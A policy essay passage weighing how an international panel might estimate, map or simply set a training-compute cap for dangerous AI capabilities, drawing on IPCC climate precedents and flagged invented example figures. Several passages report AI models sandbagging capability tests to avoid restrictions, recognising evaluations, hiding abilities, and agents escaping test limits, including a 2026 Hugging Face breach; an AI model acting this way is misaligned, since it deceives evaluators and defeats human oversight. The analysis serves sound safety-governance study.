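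The UN panel's report gives no estimate that ties a danger to an amount of training compute, and neither do Bengio and colleagues where they discuss future capabilities, loss of control and compute thresholds. Both do quote forecasts on other questions. Bengio and colleagues quote experts' numerical forecasts of AI progress, and the UN panel cites a survey in which economists' median forecast for AI's contribution to American productivity growth was about 1.2% a year to 2030, or nearly 2% if AI advances rapidly. The panels may have left out an estimate of the compute at which dangers begin only because nobody has given them one to quote, but the sceptics think there is a better reason.

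### From compute to capability

To infer danger from an amount of compute, a panel has to know how compute affects a model's performance, how performance translates into particular abilities, and what people (or the model itself) would do with those abilities. Researchers understand only the first of these reasonably well. When developers use ten times the compute, performance improves by a fairly predictable amount, and Bengio and colleagues report that this pattern has held as model size grew by six orders of magnitude.

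These "scaling laws" are observed patterns, and they may fail outside the range observed so far. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), the computer scientist Sara Hooker treated this as a limit on using compute as a proxy for risk in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024).

Later developments have mostly strengthened Hooker's case. Bengio and colleagues point out that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of benchmarks. They also warn that the computation a model uses while answering may weaken thresholds based on training compute. Researchers disagree on whether a threshold should count this computation, so two experts in the same survey can mean different things by "10^26 FLOP".

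Onset compute is the minimum needed with the methods of a given date, so a wasteful training run does not refute an estimate of it. But to estimate it, the panel would have to know the best method anyone has. Companies keep many of their methods secret and have internal systems more capable than their public ones, so a panel that works from published methods will probably overestimate onset compute.

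Abilities can also arrive suddenly. Bengio and colleagues give the example of adding large numbers, at which language models improved sharply once people prompted them to work step by step. In effect, the new prompt lowered the onset compute for this task without a larger training run. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. The answer matters because evaluators can extrapolate if success rates on a dangerous task rise from 5% to 10% to 20% over successive models, but if the ability jumps, a reassuring result at 10^26 FLOP is weak evidence about 10^27.

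Evaluators hope to catch a jump when it comes, but their tests can overstate or understate what a model can do. A model can score well because it has memorised the answers or found shortcuts through multiple-choice questions, and answering biology questions correctly does not necessarily mean it can help a novice build a weapon. In experiments that Bengio and colleagues describe, models did worse than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would trigger restrictions on their deployment. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI adds that models may recognise when they are being tested.

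Scholefield and colleagues report an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that would give a panel some reliable basis for its estimate. He argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, while a model that passes may or may not be dangerous. However, a failure is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. If a model trained with 10^27 FLOP hides a dangerous capability, the panel will conclude that the capability begins at a higher level of training compute, and will raise its estimate when it should have lowered it.

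### The state of AI risk modelling

AI risk modelling examines how AI abilities could lead to harm. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to model risks with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026), a review of the field that drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that there is no consensus on what the state of the art is.

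They compare two leading proposals, both of which grew out of work on cyberattacks. One starts from scenarios, such as a certain kind of criminal attacking a certain kind of target. The modellers estimate how often such attacks begin, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage a successful attack does. Experts then use an AI model's benchmark scores to judge how much it would raise each figure. A computer repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges to produce a range for the expected annual damage.

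The other proposal uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which the probability of each factor depends on the factors that lead to it. The network includes defences as well as attacks, and it outputs the probability that a threat crosses a threshold at which governments would act.

Both methods start from what an AI system can do. As Jackson and colleagues describe them, neither estimates what abilities a given amount of training compute produces, so even a flawless version would supply only the last part of an estimate of the training compute at which dangerous capabilities begin.

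Most existing risk models treat their inputs as independent, even though AI abilities tend to improve together. An AI model that writes good malware, for example, is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Suppose an attack has five steps, and experts give an AI model a 50% chance of being capable of each. If the steps are independent, the AI model has about a 3% chance of being capable of all five. If it can do either all of them or none, the chance is 50%. Modelling these links properly is laborious because someone has to estimate how strongly each pair of inputs is linked, and five inputs form ten pairs while ten inputs form 45.

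It is also hard to tell whether a finished model is any good. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but nobody can do this for AI catastrophes, which have not happened and which the modellers hope to help prevent. The experts who supply the numbers also have little past data to calibrate their judgement on. Workshop participants doubted that more detailed models were worth building under these conditions, and Jackson and colleagues warn that the extra detail may create a false sense of accuracy. They add that many current methods may give only a lower bound on risk, because modellers cover only some of the ways harm could happen. Underestimating risk is the dangerous error for onset compute, because a panel that overlooks half the routes to harm will place the onset too high, and a government relying on it will set too loose a cap.

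Yet these experts, who know the field's weaknesses, do not recommend abandoning numerical estimates. Jackson and colleagues want modellers to compare several models with different assumptions. Agreement between the models should raise confidence, and disagreement should show which assumptions matter most. Participants also saw value in combining many weak signals to get at least an order-of-magnitude estimate.

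This is good advice, but it helps less with setting a cap than with most other uses. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can give different estimates of the total damage and still show the same safeguard preventing the most. A ranking is not enough for governments choosing a cap, because they need a level, which these models are worst at estimating. The models are also hard to combine, because nobody can work out how much weight to give each one until there are outcomes to compare them with. Weather forecasters can weight their models by how accurately they predict.

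### Probabilities without a reference class

A panel without a trusted model can still ask experts for their own probabilities, as the IPCC's guidance allows. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to governments' use of such figures for existential risk from AI, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad. Their essay in AI as Normal Technology, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accuses forecasters in its subtitle of laundering speculation "through pseudo-quantification". They accept that by the time there is concrete evidence of such a risk, it may be too late to act. But they argue that governments have to prioritise, and do not worry much about an alien invasion, so they need some basis for taking a risk seriously.

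An insurer who gives a house a one-in-a-thousand chance of burning down this year has counted fires in similar houses, which statisticians call a *reference class*. An astronomer who estimates the chance of an asteroid strike can calculate orbits. An expert who gives a 9% chance that onset is at or below 10^26 FLOP has no reference class and no comparable calculation, and is expressing a feeling as a number. If a panel averages forty such numbers and negotiators write the average into a treaty, the figure gains a great deal of authority without any additional evidence to support it.

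This objection is weaker for onset compute than for extinction. Developers can test a model soon after they train it, so some forecasts of onset could be checked within a few years. AI models have also acquired many harmless abilities at roughly known amounts of compute, which gives forecasters a rough reference class. It is a better guide to some dangers than to others. Helping a novice through a laboratory procedure resembles things that models already do, but for loss of control, Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about which combination of abilities it would take and how advanced those abilities would have to be. Some experts consider the scenario implausible. If a survey asked all of them for the onset compute of loss of control, they would be answering several different questions.

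In a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, as the blog was then called, Aryeh Englander asked whether forecasts that are too unreliable to justify restrictions on AI are also too unreliable to show that restrictions are unnecessary or harmful. They are, and having no cap also rests on a guess, but that does not make the 9% any more reliable.

### How an estimate ages

Suppose a panel got past all this and published a sound estimate. It would soon be out of date. Citing a 2024 study, Bengio and colleagues report that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year, though the data cannot rule out rates from twofold to sixfold. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a training run of c FLOP that starts t years from now will achieve as much as a run of c × g^t FLOP would today. The probability curve t years after publication is therefore

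F_t(c) = F_0(c × g^t)

where F_0 is the curve on the day the panel publishes it. Over a five-year assessment cycle, onset compute falls by a factor of 32 if efficiency doubles every year, 243 if it triples, and 7,776 if it improves sixfold. On the example distribution, the chance that a run of 10^26 FLOP reaches onset rises as follows:

| Years since publication | Twofold a year | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
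|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 1 | 13% | 15% | 21% |
| 2 | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| 3 | 23% | 35% | 59% |
| 5 | 37% | 60% | 90% |

A government that wanted to hold its risk steady would have to keep lowering its cap. With a risk tolerance of 1%, its cap would start at 10^24.5 FLOP and fall by a factor of three each year, reaching 10^22.1 FLOP after five years. The ten thousand chips that took almost four days to reach the original cap would reach the new one in 22 minutes.

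This compounding is easy to underestimate. Bengio and colleagues write that if efficiency keeps improving at the upper bound of current estimates, developers could match a given capability with 10–100 times less compute by 2030. But a sixfold improvement each year from early 2026, when the report was published, to early 2030 would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 1,300. A reduction of 10–100 times over those four years implies an annual improvement of only 1.8 to 3.2 times.

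The rate may not hold either. The estimates describe how efficiently language models reach a given level of performance, but the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability might fall faster or more slowly. AI could also speed up the research, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites reports that AI developers use AI to generate 75% of their new code. An average rate also doesn't capture the effect of single discoveries like the step-by-step prompt, which can suddenly lower the point at which one ability appears.

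Even so, ageing is a weaker objection to likelihood ranges than the table suggests, because much of the change is predictable. Suppose the panel treated twofold to sixfold as a 90% range for a constant annual rate. After five years, its uncertainty about the rate would widen the example distribution's standard deviation from 1.5 to about 1.67 orders of magnitude. The upper end of the "likely" range would then be about 1,500 times the lower end, up from 730 times at the start. That is a real loss of precision, but most of the range's width in orders of magnitude would still come from not knowing where onset lies now.

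### What dates, revisions and low confidence can fix

Supporters of likelihood ranges say that, because estimates go out of date, the panel should date each one, state which training methods it assumes, and revise it every year. An estimate for the methods of 1 January 2027 will still apply to those methods later, and a government can adjust it for whatever rate of progress it believes in. A cautious government can also allow for a year of progress in advance. If it tolerates a 17% risk and assumes sixfold progress a year, it would set its cap at 10^25.8 FLOP instead of 10^26.6, and the risk would reach 17% only when the next estimate was due.

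A year between updates may be too long, though. The leaders of the *International AI Safety Report* said in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year could no longer keep up with the field, so they had begun to issue shorter Key Updates between editions. The first came out in October 2025, according to PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review include a draft treaty whose parties would meet at least once a year to reconsider their compute threshold, and a suggestion from the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler to make revisions as often as every couple of months.

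The experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe would time revisions at least partly by events. A much more capable model, a new kind of attack or the failure of a key assumption would each trigger a revision. The panel would therefore have to keep a list of its assumptions, with the evidence for each and how confident the panel is in it, and someone would have to watch for news that undermines any of them. For an estimate of onset compute, the list would have to include at least the rate of efficiency gains and the best known training method.

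Revising the cap does not affect models that developers have already trained. Suppose a company lawfully trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Nobody can take the model back, and anyone can apply techniques developed later to it. The model might then gain a dangerous ability without another large training run, so lowering the cap would not prevent it.

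The other standard reply is that the panel should publish an estimate labeled "low confidence" rather than none. This addresses the objection that the panel claims to know more than it does, at least for readers who remember the label. But negotiators may not be able to use the label, because they have to write a specific figure, such as 10^26, into the agreement, and the confidence level appears only in the panel's report.

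The label also doesn't help with the low tail, which cautious governments need most. The example distribution is a normal curve, but statisticians often use a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails, called a t-distribution. A t-distribution with three degrees of freedom can have the same median and the same "likely" range, from 10^26.6 to 10^29.4 FLOP. Yet its 1% point is about 10^22.3 FLOP instead of 10^24.5, roughly 180 times lower. Surveying experts could not settle which curve is right, since hardly anyone has opinions that precise about events that unlikely. The cap for a government with a tolerance of 1% would in effect depend on the panel's choice of formula.

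Testing also remains a problem. If a panel defines onset by a particular test, as in the sample statements that mention Annex A, its estimate is clear and checkable, but it forecasts only when a model will pass that test. If models can hide their abilities, or can pass without being dangerous, the panel may forecast the test result correctly and still misjudge when models become dangerous.

### What scenarios leave to governments

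The sceptics' alternative also has a serious weakness, because a government cannot derive a cap from a set of scenarios without adding the judgement that the panel left out. Suppose, for illustration, that the panel matched the four OECD scenarios to annual efficiency gains of zero, twofold, threefold and sixfold. After five years, a run of 10^26 FLOP would have a 9%, 37%, 60% or 90% chance of reaching onset, depending on the scenario. A government willing to tolerate a 17% chance could allow the run only if progress stalls. It could plan for the worst scenario, which means a very low cap, or it could decide how likely each scenario is. The second option still relies on probabilities, but they are the government's own and no other government can inspect them.

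Englander's comment suggests a middle course of looking for policies that do some good across the whole range of estimates. Requiring developers to report large training runs is probably one of them. A strict cap is harder to judge because its cost depends heavily on which scenario comes true.

Scenarios can also miss much of the disagreement they are meant to record. In the productivity survey that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites, the vast majority of the disagreement between experts was within scenarios. Experts who assumed the same progress in AI still expected very different effects on the economy. If the same is true of onset compute, a panel that published only four scenarios would leave out most of its experts' disagreement. It would do better to publish each expert's answer and reasons.

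The strength of the sceptics' case depends on the danger. The panel could reasonably publish a dated "likely" range, with low confidence, for AI that helps a novice with a biological weapon, provided it did not present the 1% point as a finding. The sceptics are right about loss of control, because experts do not agree on what they would be estimating. For that danger, the panel should publish scenarios and the experts' separate views, and say which test results would change them.

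## The case for mapping how risk rises and letting governments draw the line

Likelihood ranges and scenarios both depend on deciding which AI capabilities count as dangerous. Supporters of a third position want a panel to show how risk grows with training compute, and governments to choose the point at which it becomes too great. They argue that scientists should not make that choice because "dangerous" combines a fact, how much harm becomes possible, with a judgement about how much harm is acceptable.

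### "Dangerous" in the climate convention

The UN climate convention of 1992 has the same problem. Article 2 commits governments to stabilising greenhouse gases at a level that prevents "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", but doesn't specify the level. It adds only that ecosystems should have time to adapt naturally, food production should stay secure and economies should be able to develop sustainably.

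The IPCC declined to supply the missing number. It wrote in 2001 that science can provide evidence about danger, but that decisions on what counts as dangerous are "value judgments determined through socio-political processes". It also expected the answer to vary by region, because climate change affects regions differently and some can adapt better than others.

According to UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015), the IPCC scientist Chris Field told delegates in 2013 that this judgement means choosing which impacts to avoid, in what kind of future world, with what probability and for whose sake. Risk tolerance, in the example of the two governments, covers only the probability. For a cap on AI training, the definition of the dangerous capability implicitly makes the other choices. It has to specify whether a weapon that could kill a hundred people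 counts, or only one that could kill a million. It also has to specify whether to assume good hospitals and well-defended computer networks, which some countries have and others lack.

### How the burning embers work

Since 2001, the IPCC has presented this kind of information in a diagram called the "burning embers". Each ember is usually a vertical bar beside a scale of global warming since pre-industrial times, and it changes colour as the temperature rises. The original diagram had one ember for each of the IPCC's five "reasons for concern": threatened systems such as coral reefs, extreme weather, the uneven distribution of harm, total global damage, and large-scale events such as the collapse of an ice sheet.

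The first version ran from white through yellow to red. Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues, in *Burning Embers*, explain that its designers left out green because it might suggest safety. The fifth assessment report added purple and tightened the definitions:

| Colour | Risk level | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| White | Undetectable | Scientists cannot detect any impact and attribute it to climate change |
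| Yellow | Moderate | They can do both, with at least medium confidence |
| Red | High | Impacts are severe and widespread |
| Purple | Very high | Impacts are also hard to reverse, and people or ecosystems reach the limits of adaptation |

The colours blend into each other. Each transition has a starting and an ending temperature, sometimes a midpoint, and a confidence level based on the evidence and agreement behind it.

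In 2001, the authors placed the transitions by discussing the literature at their meetings until they agreed, and kept no systematic record of this. For the fifth report, authors across the volume on impacts identified 102 key risks. One chapter's team grouped these risks and used them to place the transitions, still deciding by consensus.

The IPCC's 2019 report on land used a much stricter protocol, which Zommers and colleagues describe. Eight authors compiled evidence from more than 300 articles and agreed on what each risk level meant. Each then privately gave a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate for every transition, with reasons. In a second round, they saw one another's answers without names and could revise their own. A facilitator then led a discussion of each transition until the group agreed. For the ember on the stability of food supplies, the second round brought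 the answers closer together on the transitions to moderate and to very high risk, but hardly changed the spread for the transition to high risk. Before the final discussion, therefore, the protocol did not simply push everyone towards the middle.

A report on the oceans, also from 2019, instead scored nine indicators of risk from rising seas, such as coastal flooding and the density of buildings, and converted the total into a colour. Zommers and colleagues recommend combining the methods, so that experts score defined indicators independently before discussing them.

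Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues (2025), in *Climate change risks illustrated by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)*, collected all the embers in a database. In the IPCC's sixth assessment cycle, IPCC authors had high or very high confidence in about 40% of the transitions and low confidence in about 15%, mostly transitions to very high risk. Authors can gain confidence by giving a wider range for a transition. In one case they published two ranges for the same transition and had more confidence in the wider one. Bradley and colleagues recommend the same approach for likelihoods, accepting less precision in return for more confidence.

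### How far the colours have moved

The assessed risk at a given temperature has mostly risen from one IPCC report to the next. Zommers and colleagues cite a comparison of the third and fourth assessments in which the average midpoint between moderate and high risk fell from 2.85°C to 1.5°C. The largest change was for events such as the collapse of an ice sheet, where the IPCC put the start of high risk at about 5.5°C in 2001 and below 2°C in its 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming. Marbaix and colleagues report several further shifts of roughly 1°C in the reasons for concern between the fifth and sixth reports.

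New evidence seems to explain most of this. Researchers found, for example, that ice sheets had shrunk greatly in an earlier warm period when the world was no more than 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures. But the people and definitions also changed. Only two of the nineteen people who wrote the relevant chapter in the fourth report had worked on its predecessor. The assessed risk from extreme weather fell slightly in the fifth report, probably in part because authors now had to attribute impacts to climate change before they could call the risk moderate. Zommers and colleagues do not try to separate these causes fully, and the early authors left too few records for anyone to do so with confidence.

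An AI panel would also have to adjust for gains in algorithmic efficiency. One degree of warming means the same in every report, but these gains would move every transition down the compute scale even if the panel learned nothing new. Before comparing a new diagram with an old one, the panel would have to restate the old one for current methods. Otherwise, governments could not tell whether the transitions had moved because the science had changed or only because algorithms had improved.

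### From 2°C to 1.5°C

Governments took 18 years to put a temperature on what the convention called "dangerous". At Copenhagen in 2009, heads of government reached an understanding that warming should stay below 2°C. According to Climate Analytics' *Briefing note on the report on the Structured Expert Dialogue* (2015), small island states and the least developed countries believed they needed a limit of 1.5°C to survive. In the Cancun Agreements of 2010, governments formally adopted the 2°C goal and agreed to review whether to strengthen it.

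For this review, they set up a structured expert dialogue, held in four sessions between June 2013 and February 2015. Delegates put about 260 questions to more than 70 experts, 30 of them from the IPCC. The evidence included the embers diagram, in which three of the five reasons for concern would be at high risk at 2°C and two at moderate risk, so the diagram did not settle whether 2°C was acceptable. When delegates asked about safe levels of impact, the experts answered that this involved a value judgement, and that warming at the time could already be unsafe for a village suffering severe impacts.

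The dialogue changed how its organisers described the limit. In their final report, they called 2°C a "defence line" that governments should hold while preferring less warming, and rejected the idea of a "guardrail" with safety on one side and danger on the other. They found the science on 1.5°C less robust than that on 2°C, but still listed likely advantages of the lower limit, including the survival of up to half of the world's coral reefs, and likely disadvantages, including more reliance on removing carbon dioxide from the air.

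In *2013-2015 review*, Chiew reported from Bonn in June 2015 that governments disagreed over how to use the dialogue's report and that some warned against picking and choosing from its findings. That December, in the Paris Agreement, governments committed to keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C.

This history supports the case for letting governments draw the line. They added the stricter figure of 1.5°C, despite weaker evidence for it, largely because some countries could not accept the harm expected at 2°C. No scientific panel could have made that choice for them. It is less certain how much the dialogue contributed, since the island states had campaigned for 1.5°C before it began.

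### What the embers might look like for AI

An AI panel could draw three embers against the base-10 logarithm of training compute. It would first have to define the levels for each harm, for example like this:

| Transition | Biological misuse | Cyberattack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetectable to moderate | A model measurably improves novices' results on some steps towards a weapon | Investigators can attribute damaging attacks to AI | AI agents break out of their limits, but people soon stop them |
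| Moderate to high | A model gives novices substantial help with the whole task | AI causes severe attacks in many countries | Agents evade determined efforts to stop them for weeks |
| High to very high | Novices could cause an epidemic that existing defences would not contain | Attacks disable essential services faster than people can restore them | People cannot regain control |

These are levels of risk, whereas most tests measure capability. Jackson and colleagues stress that a capability is a source of risk, and that the harm also depends on who uses the model and how well their targets defend themselves. The panel would therefore have to state what protections it assumes. The IPCC already draws embers with and without ambitious adaptation to climate change. Marbaix and colleagues found that for human systems, strong adaptation delays the start of the typical transition to high risk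 by 0.5°C and its end by 1°C. An AI panel could draw one set of embers for models with their developers' safeguards and another for models whose weights have leaked, since anyone who has the weights may be able to remove the safeguards.

For biological misuse, the best evidence for the lower transitions would come from trials comparing novices who work with a model to novices who work without one. Nobody can ethically test the last transition, so the panel would have to rely on expert judgement. Jackson and colleagues warn that attacks made without AI will become harder to observe as attackers adopt it, and that trials with recruited participants may become the only way to measure what AI adds.

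Incident records should help place the transitions for cyberattack, but software vulnerability databases typically do not record AI's contribution, even where other sources confirm it. The panel could supplement the records with tests on realistic simulated networks, such as those of the UK AI Security Institute. For loss of control, the 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would be evidence for the lowest transition. To place any of this evidence on the scale, the panel would also need to know how much compute went into each model, which developers do not always disclose.

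The numbers below are invented and apply to the methods of 1 January 2027, with no safeguards. The transition from moderate to high biological risk is the "likely" range of the example distribution.

| Transition | Biological misuse (log10 FLOP) | Cyberattack (log10 FLOP) | Loss of control (log10 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetectable to moderate | 25–26.5, medium confidence | 24–25.5, high confidence | 25.5–27, low confidence |
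| Moderate to high | 26.6–29.4, low confidence | 26–28, medium confidence | Not placed |
| High to very high | 29.5–32, low confidence | 28.5–31, low confidence | Not placed |

The gaps are deliberate, because experts do not agree on what loss of control would require. IPCC authors writing about mountains also left embers out because they judged their evidence insufficient, and those writing about Central and South America deleted a draft diagram after trouble with the elicitation method. Marbaix and colleagues caution that a missing ember does not mean a smaller risk. The AI panel should fill its gaps with grey hatching, because white would look like an absence of risk.

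Governments could use this diagram to choose quite different caps. One that wanted no ember to start turning red would choose 10^26 FLOP, where the transition to high cyber risk begins. One that trusted its cyber defences and worried only about biology would choose 10^26.6, four times as much. A third might accept the midpoint of the biological transition and choose 10^28. A government that most feared loss of control would find little guidance in the diagram beyond the lowest transition.

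The diagram also misleads very cautious governments. In the example distribution, there is a 1% chance that high biological risk begins at or below 10^24.5 FLOP, where the biological ember is still white. A government with a 1% risk tolerance would have to set its cap in a part of the bar that looks harmless. The panel could avoid this by publishing a probability curve for each transition alongside the colours. The experts on the 2019 land report produced such curves from their individual answers, but an AI panel that did so would again be estimating likelihoods and would face all the difficulties the sceptics describe.

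### What became of the Seoul promise

In May 2024, governments came close to accepting the task that this position gives them. Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds at which the risks from advanced AI would be severe without appropriate mitigations. They said such risks could come from AI able to give non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or able to evade human oversight. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The United States signed the statement. MLex (2024) reported that China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreement.

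Companies also promised, in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the AI Seoul Summit (2024), to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), sixteen developers signed and agreed to publish their frameworks before the Paris summit.

The Paris summit did not take up either promise. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* says the summit ignored them entirely. That article is a polemic, but RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* agrees on this point and adds that the programme left out any follow-up from the companies. The United States and the United Kingdom then refused to sign the summit's final statement. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address harder questions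 about national security.

Companies have since published frameworks with their own thresholds. Jackson and colleagues find that the thresholds set since Seoul are largely qualitative or based on capabilities. Phrases such as "meaningful uplift" identify the right concern but are too vague to enforce consistently. Companies have set most of the thresholds so far, and in doing so they have also decided how much risk everyone else should bear.

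Governments have shown little eagerness to take back the job of drawing the line. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that in the consultations before the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments were the only group to rank building countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The Dialogue would be a natural place to discuss a shared threshold, since every UN member can attend and the UN's scientific panel reports to it, but its current mandate covers only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027.

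### Values inside the diagram

A panel that maps risk can leave only some of the value judgements to governments. In the 2019 land report, for example, the experts counted a risk as moderate if it was likely to affect fewer than a million people. If they had chosen ten million, the transition to high risk would have moved up the scale on the same evidence. The transitions on an AI ember would also move if the panel redefined "severe". In the fourth assessment report, IPCC authors listed the importance of the threatened system among their criteria but did not apply that criterion, because they thought policymakers should make that judgement. They still had to decide which systems to include.

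The choice of embers also affects what governments argue about. The three AI embers above show only the dangers of more training, not the medicines or economic growth that a cap might delay. A country hoping to catch up with the United States might reasonably call that biased. The panel could add an ember for the harm a strict cap would do. The IPCC did something similar in its land report, which showed the risks of growing large areas of bioenergy crops to limit warming.

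Combining embers takes still more judgement. Marbaix and colleagues calculate averages by assigning 0 to undetectable risk, 1 to moderate, 2 to high and 3 to very high, so a high risk counts twice as much as a moderate one. They acknowledge that any such scale is partly arbitrary. An AI panel would do better to keep its embers separate and publish the physical quantities behind them, such as the number of people affected, so that a government could assign the risk levels itself.

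Governments noticed long ago that the diagram's colours can affect how people interpret the risks. The 2007 IPCC report described the reasons for concern in words but included no updated embers diagram. Some critics said that the method relied too heavily on expert judgement. Grist's *Why you should believe the IPCC* relays a report by the journalist Andrew Revkin that the main opposition came from American, Chinese, Russian and Saudi officials. An AI compute cap would bind the United States and China soonest. *Climate change and the geographies of objectivity* (Mahony, 2015) found that people had used the diagram to argue both for and against the existence of a global threshold of danger. This suggests that the diagram had not committed people to one answer, but also that it had not brought them closer to agreement.

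Some governments may not want to choose the limit themselves, because a limit on AI training will cost somebody money and a minister can defend it more easily as a scientific finding than as a preference. Governments did this to some extent in the Cancun decision, where they described deep cuts in emissions to keep warming below 2°C as "required according to science" and cited the IPCC. Nine years earlier, the IPCC had told them that the choice of level was theirs. The organisers of the expert dialogue also blurred the division between assessing risk and choosing a limit when they advised governments to aim well below 2°C.

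The UN's AI panel is trying to leave the choice of limit to governments by making no policy recommendations. But if it published an embers diagram, journalists and negotiators would probably treat the point where yellow turns to red as its recommended cap, even if the accompanying text said otherwise. The panel could make this harder by asking governments to define the risk levels in writing before its experts estimate where each one begins. Governments would then share responsibility for the colours and could not easily blame the scientists for where the red starts.

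## The case for setting a cap without an agreed estimate

A panel could need years to agree on ranges, scenarios or embers, and developers will keep training larger models in the meantime. Some advocates of a cap would therefore set it now, at a level chosen by judgement, and correct it later. They do not claim to know where onset compute lies. They argue that a cap set too low causes some delay but can be raised, while a cap set too high may let someone build a system that nobody can recall.

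### The evidence dilemma

Both existing panels call the problem behind this view the "evidence dilemma". As Bengio and colleagues describe it, AI improves quickly but evidence about its risks comes in slowly, so governments risk locking in measures that do not work if they act early, and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI stresses the second risk, that by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late to act on it. Bengio leads both bodies, so this is probably a difference of emphasis. It still matters for a cap, because the first description implies that setting one too early can also be a mistake.

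UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" when the UN panel released its preliminary report, according to Global Issues' *'The science is here'* (2026). He meant shared rules for AI in general, not a limit on training.

The most detailed case against waiting comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which opposes building superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks) under present conditions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would stop anyone from building it. The researchers point out that nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous capabilities, and they want governments to act before anyone trains a dangerous model because the options get worse afterwards. Governments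 would then have to control who runs that model as well as who trains the next one, which requires more intrusive inspections. A model that could automate AI research might also find algorithms that make up for a shortage of chips. Meanwhile, chips keep spreading, and governments may start building secret facilities.

They also think that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, so the decision does not depend on whether the true figure is 10% or 30%.

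A low cap needs less scientific agreement than a high one. Take the two camps from the earlier example, whose median estimates of onset were 10^27 and 10^29 FLOP. They gave a run of 10^26 FLOP a 19% and a 0.4% chance of reaching onset, so a government with a risk tolerance of 1% would have to know which camp was right. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, the chances are 0.3% and 0.0003%, so that government could accept a cap at that level on either view. The camps would still disagree about how much the government gives up by setting the cap so low, since the second camp thinks the government could allow runs about 275 times larger than the cap.

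### Whether onset is already behind the frontier

Waiting for an estimate makes even less sense if developers have already passed the point where a dangerous capability begins, and there is some evidence that they have. In 2025, companies added safeguards after tests of whether their models could help with biological weapons proved inconclusive. In July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that leading developers had begun to restrict models that exceeded the companies' own risk thresholds. In November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models.

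None of this measures where dangerous capabilities begin. A developer may restrict a model because its tests were inconclusive, and companies set their own thresholds. Companies also have mixed motives, since a reputation for dangerously powerful models may attract investors as well as regulators. Axios reported the employees' opinions rather than test results, although the employees probably know the models better than any outsider.

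The evidence is even weaker for loss of control. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities it would require. That judgement looks less secure after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face later that year, but escaping a test environment is much easier than keeping people from ever regaining control. It is therefore plausible that frontier systems can already give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, at least if "help" is defined loosely, but unproven that they have the capabilities needed for loss of control.

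Suppose evaluators did establish that a model trained with 10^27 FLOP had the dangerous capability. Onset compute D would then have to be at or below 10^27, and for any smaller amount c the new probability would be

P(D ≤ c, given D ≤ 10^27) = F(c) / F(10^27)

The example distribution gives about a 25% chance that dangerous capabilities begin at or below 10^27 FLOP, so proof that the frontier, at 10^27, is dangerous would roughly quadruple every probability below that point. The chance that a run of 10^24 FLOP reaches onset would rise from 0.4% to 1.5%. A government that tolerates a 17% chance would have to lower its cap from 10^26.6 to 10^25.4 FLOP, and one that tolerates 1% would have to lower it from 10^24.5 to 10^23.8. Governments with such proof would therefore have reason to set the cap well below the frontier, but they would still need a curve, or a guess, to decide how far below.

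### How the drafts arrive at a number

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a limit that the ten thousand chips from the earlier example would reach in about 28 hours. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP. Developers had published the weights of many of them, so governments could prevent large modifications to those models but could not stop people from using them.

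They describe these numbers as guesses and would rather limit capabilities directly, if anyone could predict them before training. They chose 10^24 operations because they expect models of that size to be safe with 2025 algorithms, and because it leaves a margin for better ones. They chose the lower figure, 10^22, because sixteen H100s, a common type of AI chip, need about a week to perform that many operations, so hobbyists would not cross the line by accident. Models of that size have also appeared harmless so far. The same sixteen chips would need two years to reach 10^24, which makes cheating with a small hidden cluster impractical.

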